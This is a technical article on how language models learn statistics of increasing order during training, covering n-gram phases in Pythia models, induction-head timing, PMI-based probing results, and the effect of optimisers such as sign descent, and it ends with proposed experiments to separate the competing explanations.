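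Comparisons between models also suggest that a shortage of data is not the main limit on the early phases. Larger Pythia models move through the n-gram sequence on less text than smaller ones, and the OpenWebText models generally needed less text than the Pythia models. Chang's GPT-2 models were closest to word frequencies after about 33 million tokens, while the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was closest after 537 million. If the number of examples determined when each phase occurred, these figures should be closer together.

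The token count alone also doesn't determine when induction heads appear. For a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that they appear after 46 million tokens with a batch of 16 sequences and after 170 million with a batch of 128. The larger batch needs fewer steps but nearly four times as much text, so the timing depends on both the number of updates and the amount of data in each.

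Sample size matters more for longer contexts. In Cagnetta and colleagues' TinyStories figures, going from distance 1 to distance 5 takes about 17 times as much data. The data needed by an n-gram counter grows much faster, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible contexts by the vocabulary size. The researchers therefore expect n-gram models, unlike deep networks, to learn the patterns within reach too slowly for their scaling law to hold.

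A counter would thus go through the same sequence, but with different timing. It would probably learn short n-grams sooner than Pythia, because optimisation seems to be the main limit on how fast the network learns them, and long ones later, because networks gain from treating similar contexts alike.

### What a trigram adds to a bigram

The evidence for the sequence itself may be weaker than it looks, because n-gram measures overlap. A word's bigram probability is high partly because the word is common. In their 2026 probing study of Pythia, Wang and colleagues separated the parts with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

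PMI(x; y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

It is zero for independent words and positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. The log-probability of the next token splits exactly into such parts:

log P(next | previous) = log P(next) + PMI(next; previous)

log P(next | previous two) = log P(next | previous) + PMI(next; older | previous)

The last term is the extra information the older token gives once the previous one is known. In the toy corpus from earlier, the log-probability of "dog" on its own is −2.32 bits. Knowing that the previous word is "the" adds 1.32 bits, and knowing that the word before that is "and" adds 1.00. The total is 0, which means that "dog" has a probability of 1 after "and the".

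Wang's group trained linear probes to estimate each quantity from the internal activity of two Pythia models. The table gives the share of the variation that the best layer's probe explained at the end of training, for n-grams that the probe had not seen:

| Quantity | 410 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram log-probability | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| Bigram log-probability | 0.835 | 0.824 |
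| Bigram PMI | 0.644 | 0.625 |
| Trigram log-probability | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| Trigram PMI | 0.157 | 0.179 |

The probes recover little of what the third token adds to a trigram. These models encode trigram log-probabilities almost as well as bigram ones, but most of that score comes from the unigram and bigram parts. Noise may partly explain the weak recovery, since the researchers used unsmoothed counts from Wikipedia text, which give unreliable estimates for rare trigrams. Trigram PMI also doesn't isolate third-order structure, because it is positive whenever the older token is directly related to the next one.

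The same study measured how strongly the loss gradient aligned with each probe's direction, compared with a control probe. During the first 32 steps, this measure was positive in 64% of cases for unigrams, 75% for bigram PMI and 22% for trigram PMI in the larger model, and in 56%, 71% and 33% of cases in the smaller model. On this measure, the information added by the third token comes later, but unigrams do not come before the information added by the second token. The values were so close to zero at this stage that the comparison is only suggestive.

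In a side result from Michaelov and colleagues, the point at which models appeared to learn about meaning depended on how much the measure of meaning overlapped with word frequency. They measured the similarity in meaning between a word and its context with two sets of word vectors. With vectors from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, similarity tracked the models' predictions most closely at about the same time as unigram probability did. With vectors from Wikipedia, the peak came closer to that of trigrams. The Common Crawl measure had a correlation of almost 0.7 with word frequency, and the Wikipedia measure about half that.

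Overlap between the n-gram scores can't explain the whole sequence of peaks. If trigram scores correlated with the models' predictions only because they reflect word frequencies, all the correlations would peak together, and they don't. Separate phases also appeared in the regression that included both unigram and 5-gram scores. The sequence is real, but we can infer little from a trigram peak about how much the model has learned specifically about trigrams.

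### One rule for every word pair

Order may also be the wrong measure of difficulty. The induction pattern "a b … a b" involves four positions, so across the corpus it is a fourth-order statistic. If order alone determined when a network learns something, the network should learn induction after almost everything that involves two or three tokens. The following argument that it could learn induction sooner is an inference from how the pattern works, not a published result.

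If 1% of tokens complete a repeated pair, one Pythia step contains about 21,000 examples. A learner that stored a separate entry for each of the 2.5 billion possible pairs would get, on average, one example for every 119,000 entries, and would learn almost nothing from that step. All 21,000 examples would instead train the same rule if the learner had only one, "find the last occurrence of this token and copy what followed".

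In terms of moments, the induction pattern is a sum of billions of fourth-order averages, one for each pair of tokens a and b. Each average is too small to detect alone, but they all contribute in the same direction, so their sum is easy to detect. The order also drops from four to two if the text is described with different variables. If one variable records whether the tokens at two positions match, and another records whether the tokens just after them match, then induction is a correlation between those two variables. A statistic's order therefore depends on the variables used to describe the text, and a network can build new variables as it trains.

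Only some networks can pool evidence in this way. An attention head can because it applies the same comparison to all tokens and positions. Shared filters give convolutional networks a similar advantage on artificial grammars. Pooling may also explain why networks learn word frequencies so early, since every training token provides evidence about the same small set of output biases.

The timing of induction heads fits this argument. In the smaller-batch case above, they start to form after about 46 million tokens. That much text can contain at most 2% of the possible bigrams, so the model starts learning a fourth-order rule before it could have seen most second-order patterns. Many possible bigrams would never occur in any text, so the 2% figure overstates the contrast. Even with pooling, the model doesn't learn induction first, since earlier studies found that induction heads emerge after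 the model has learned common bigrams.

If the model pools evidence over all words, the shape of the word-frequency distribution should matter little. Aoyama and colleagues compared uniform, bell-shaped and Zipf-like distributions. The shape made no difference when repeats were very common and reliable, or when they were rare and unreliable. It did matter near the boundary between these two cases, where induction heads formed only on text that had Zipf-like frequencies, dependence between neighbouring words and groups of similar words.

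### Exceptions to the usual sequence

Networks don't have to learn each order of statistics before they can learn the next. Classifiers learned to recognize house numbers in photographs without any useful first-order statistics, and Edelman's transformers learned in-context bigrams sooner when token frequencies were uninformative. Both results are still compatible with the weaker claim that networks begin with the lowest order that helps.

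The lit-pixel experiment of Dragutinović and colleagues may be an exception to the weaker claim. SGD learned the first-order clue in the pixel long after it learned the digit's shape, although the shape also carried some first-order information.

The optimizer can change the order of learning even when the data stay the same. Kunstner and Bach also analysed sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam that moves every weight by the same amount at each step, using only the sign of its gradient. With sign descent, the time an entry in their bigram model takes to reach P(j | i) depends on that probability and no longer on how common token i is. They estimate that, for vocabularies of the usual size, sign descent reaches a good solution about 100 times faster than gradient descent.

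This result assumes that every step uses all the data. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) shows that smaller batches can bring the sequence back, so that even a simplified version of Muon learns strong patterns first.

Under sign descent, noise makes the size of the gradient matter, because a larger gradient gives the right sign more often. Suppose two patterns contribute gradients of 0.3 and 0.1, each to a different weight. Without noise, both weights move a full step each time. If random variation between batches has a standard deviation of 1, the sign is often wrong, and the average movement falls to 0.24 of a step for the stronger pattern and 0.08 for the weaker one.

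The same data can therefore produce a sequence or not, depending on the batch size. All the patterns in these analyses are second-order, so the results concern the patterns' strength and frequency, not the sequence in which networks learn statistics of different orders.

Biderman's group also describe OpenFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and appears to learn one spatial dimension after another. Its early predictions resemble the final shape flattened onto the directions in which that shape varies most. The group leave open which kind of simplicity bias this is. Those directions come from covariances alone, so the sequence looks more like learning the strongest directions first than learning lower-order statistics first.

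### Experiments that would separate the explanations

In natural text, low order, high frequency and large improvements in the loss usually go together. In artificial text, an experimenter can set them separately. The table describes pairs of patterns and what each explanation predicts, if everything not mentioned is equal:

| Patterns in the data | If order decides | If frequency decides | If usefulness decides |
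|---|---|---|---|
| A two-token pattern, and a three-token pattern that occurs ten times as often | Two-token first | Three-token first | Three-token first |
| Two equally frequent two-token patterns, one more reliable | Together | Together | More reliable first |
| A common two-token pattern that helps a little, and a rare one that helps a lot, with the same total benefit | Together | Common first | Together |
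| A two-token and a three-token pattern with the same frequency and total benefit | Two-token first | Together | Together |

Some of the evidence for the second row already exists. In the experiments of Yüksel and colleagues, all the interactions involved two tokens, and the transformer learned the most influential ones first. Ben Arous and colleagues studied a case close to the last row. They found that a single neuron needs far more examples to learn a higher-order signal than an equally strong second-order one, so order has its own effect, at least when no lower-order signal helps the neuron learn the higher-order one. No published study appears to have run the comparison in the last row on natural text.

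The three-token pattern in these tests would need to be like the three coins, with no information in any pair of tokens. Otherwise the network could learn part of it as a second-order statistic.

Sample size requires a different test, because a model that reads each text once gets more data and more updates at the same time. One could train a model on a fixed corpus and use all of it at every step. If a shortage of examples causes the sequence, the model should start learning every pattern in the corpus at the same time. If optimisation causes it, the sequence should remain, as it does in Kunstner and Bach's model under gradient descent.

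One could test pooling by comparing how soon a transformer learns two equally common and equally reliable patterns that each involve four positions. One is the induction pattern, in which a single rule determines the fourth token for every pair of a and b. In the other, a random table determines the fourth token, with a separate entry for each pair. The transformer should learn both at about the same time if order or frequency determines when it learns a pattern, but it should learn induction much sooner if pooling matters.
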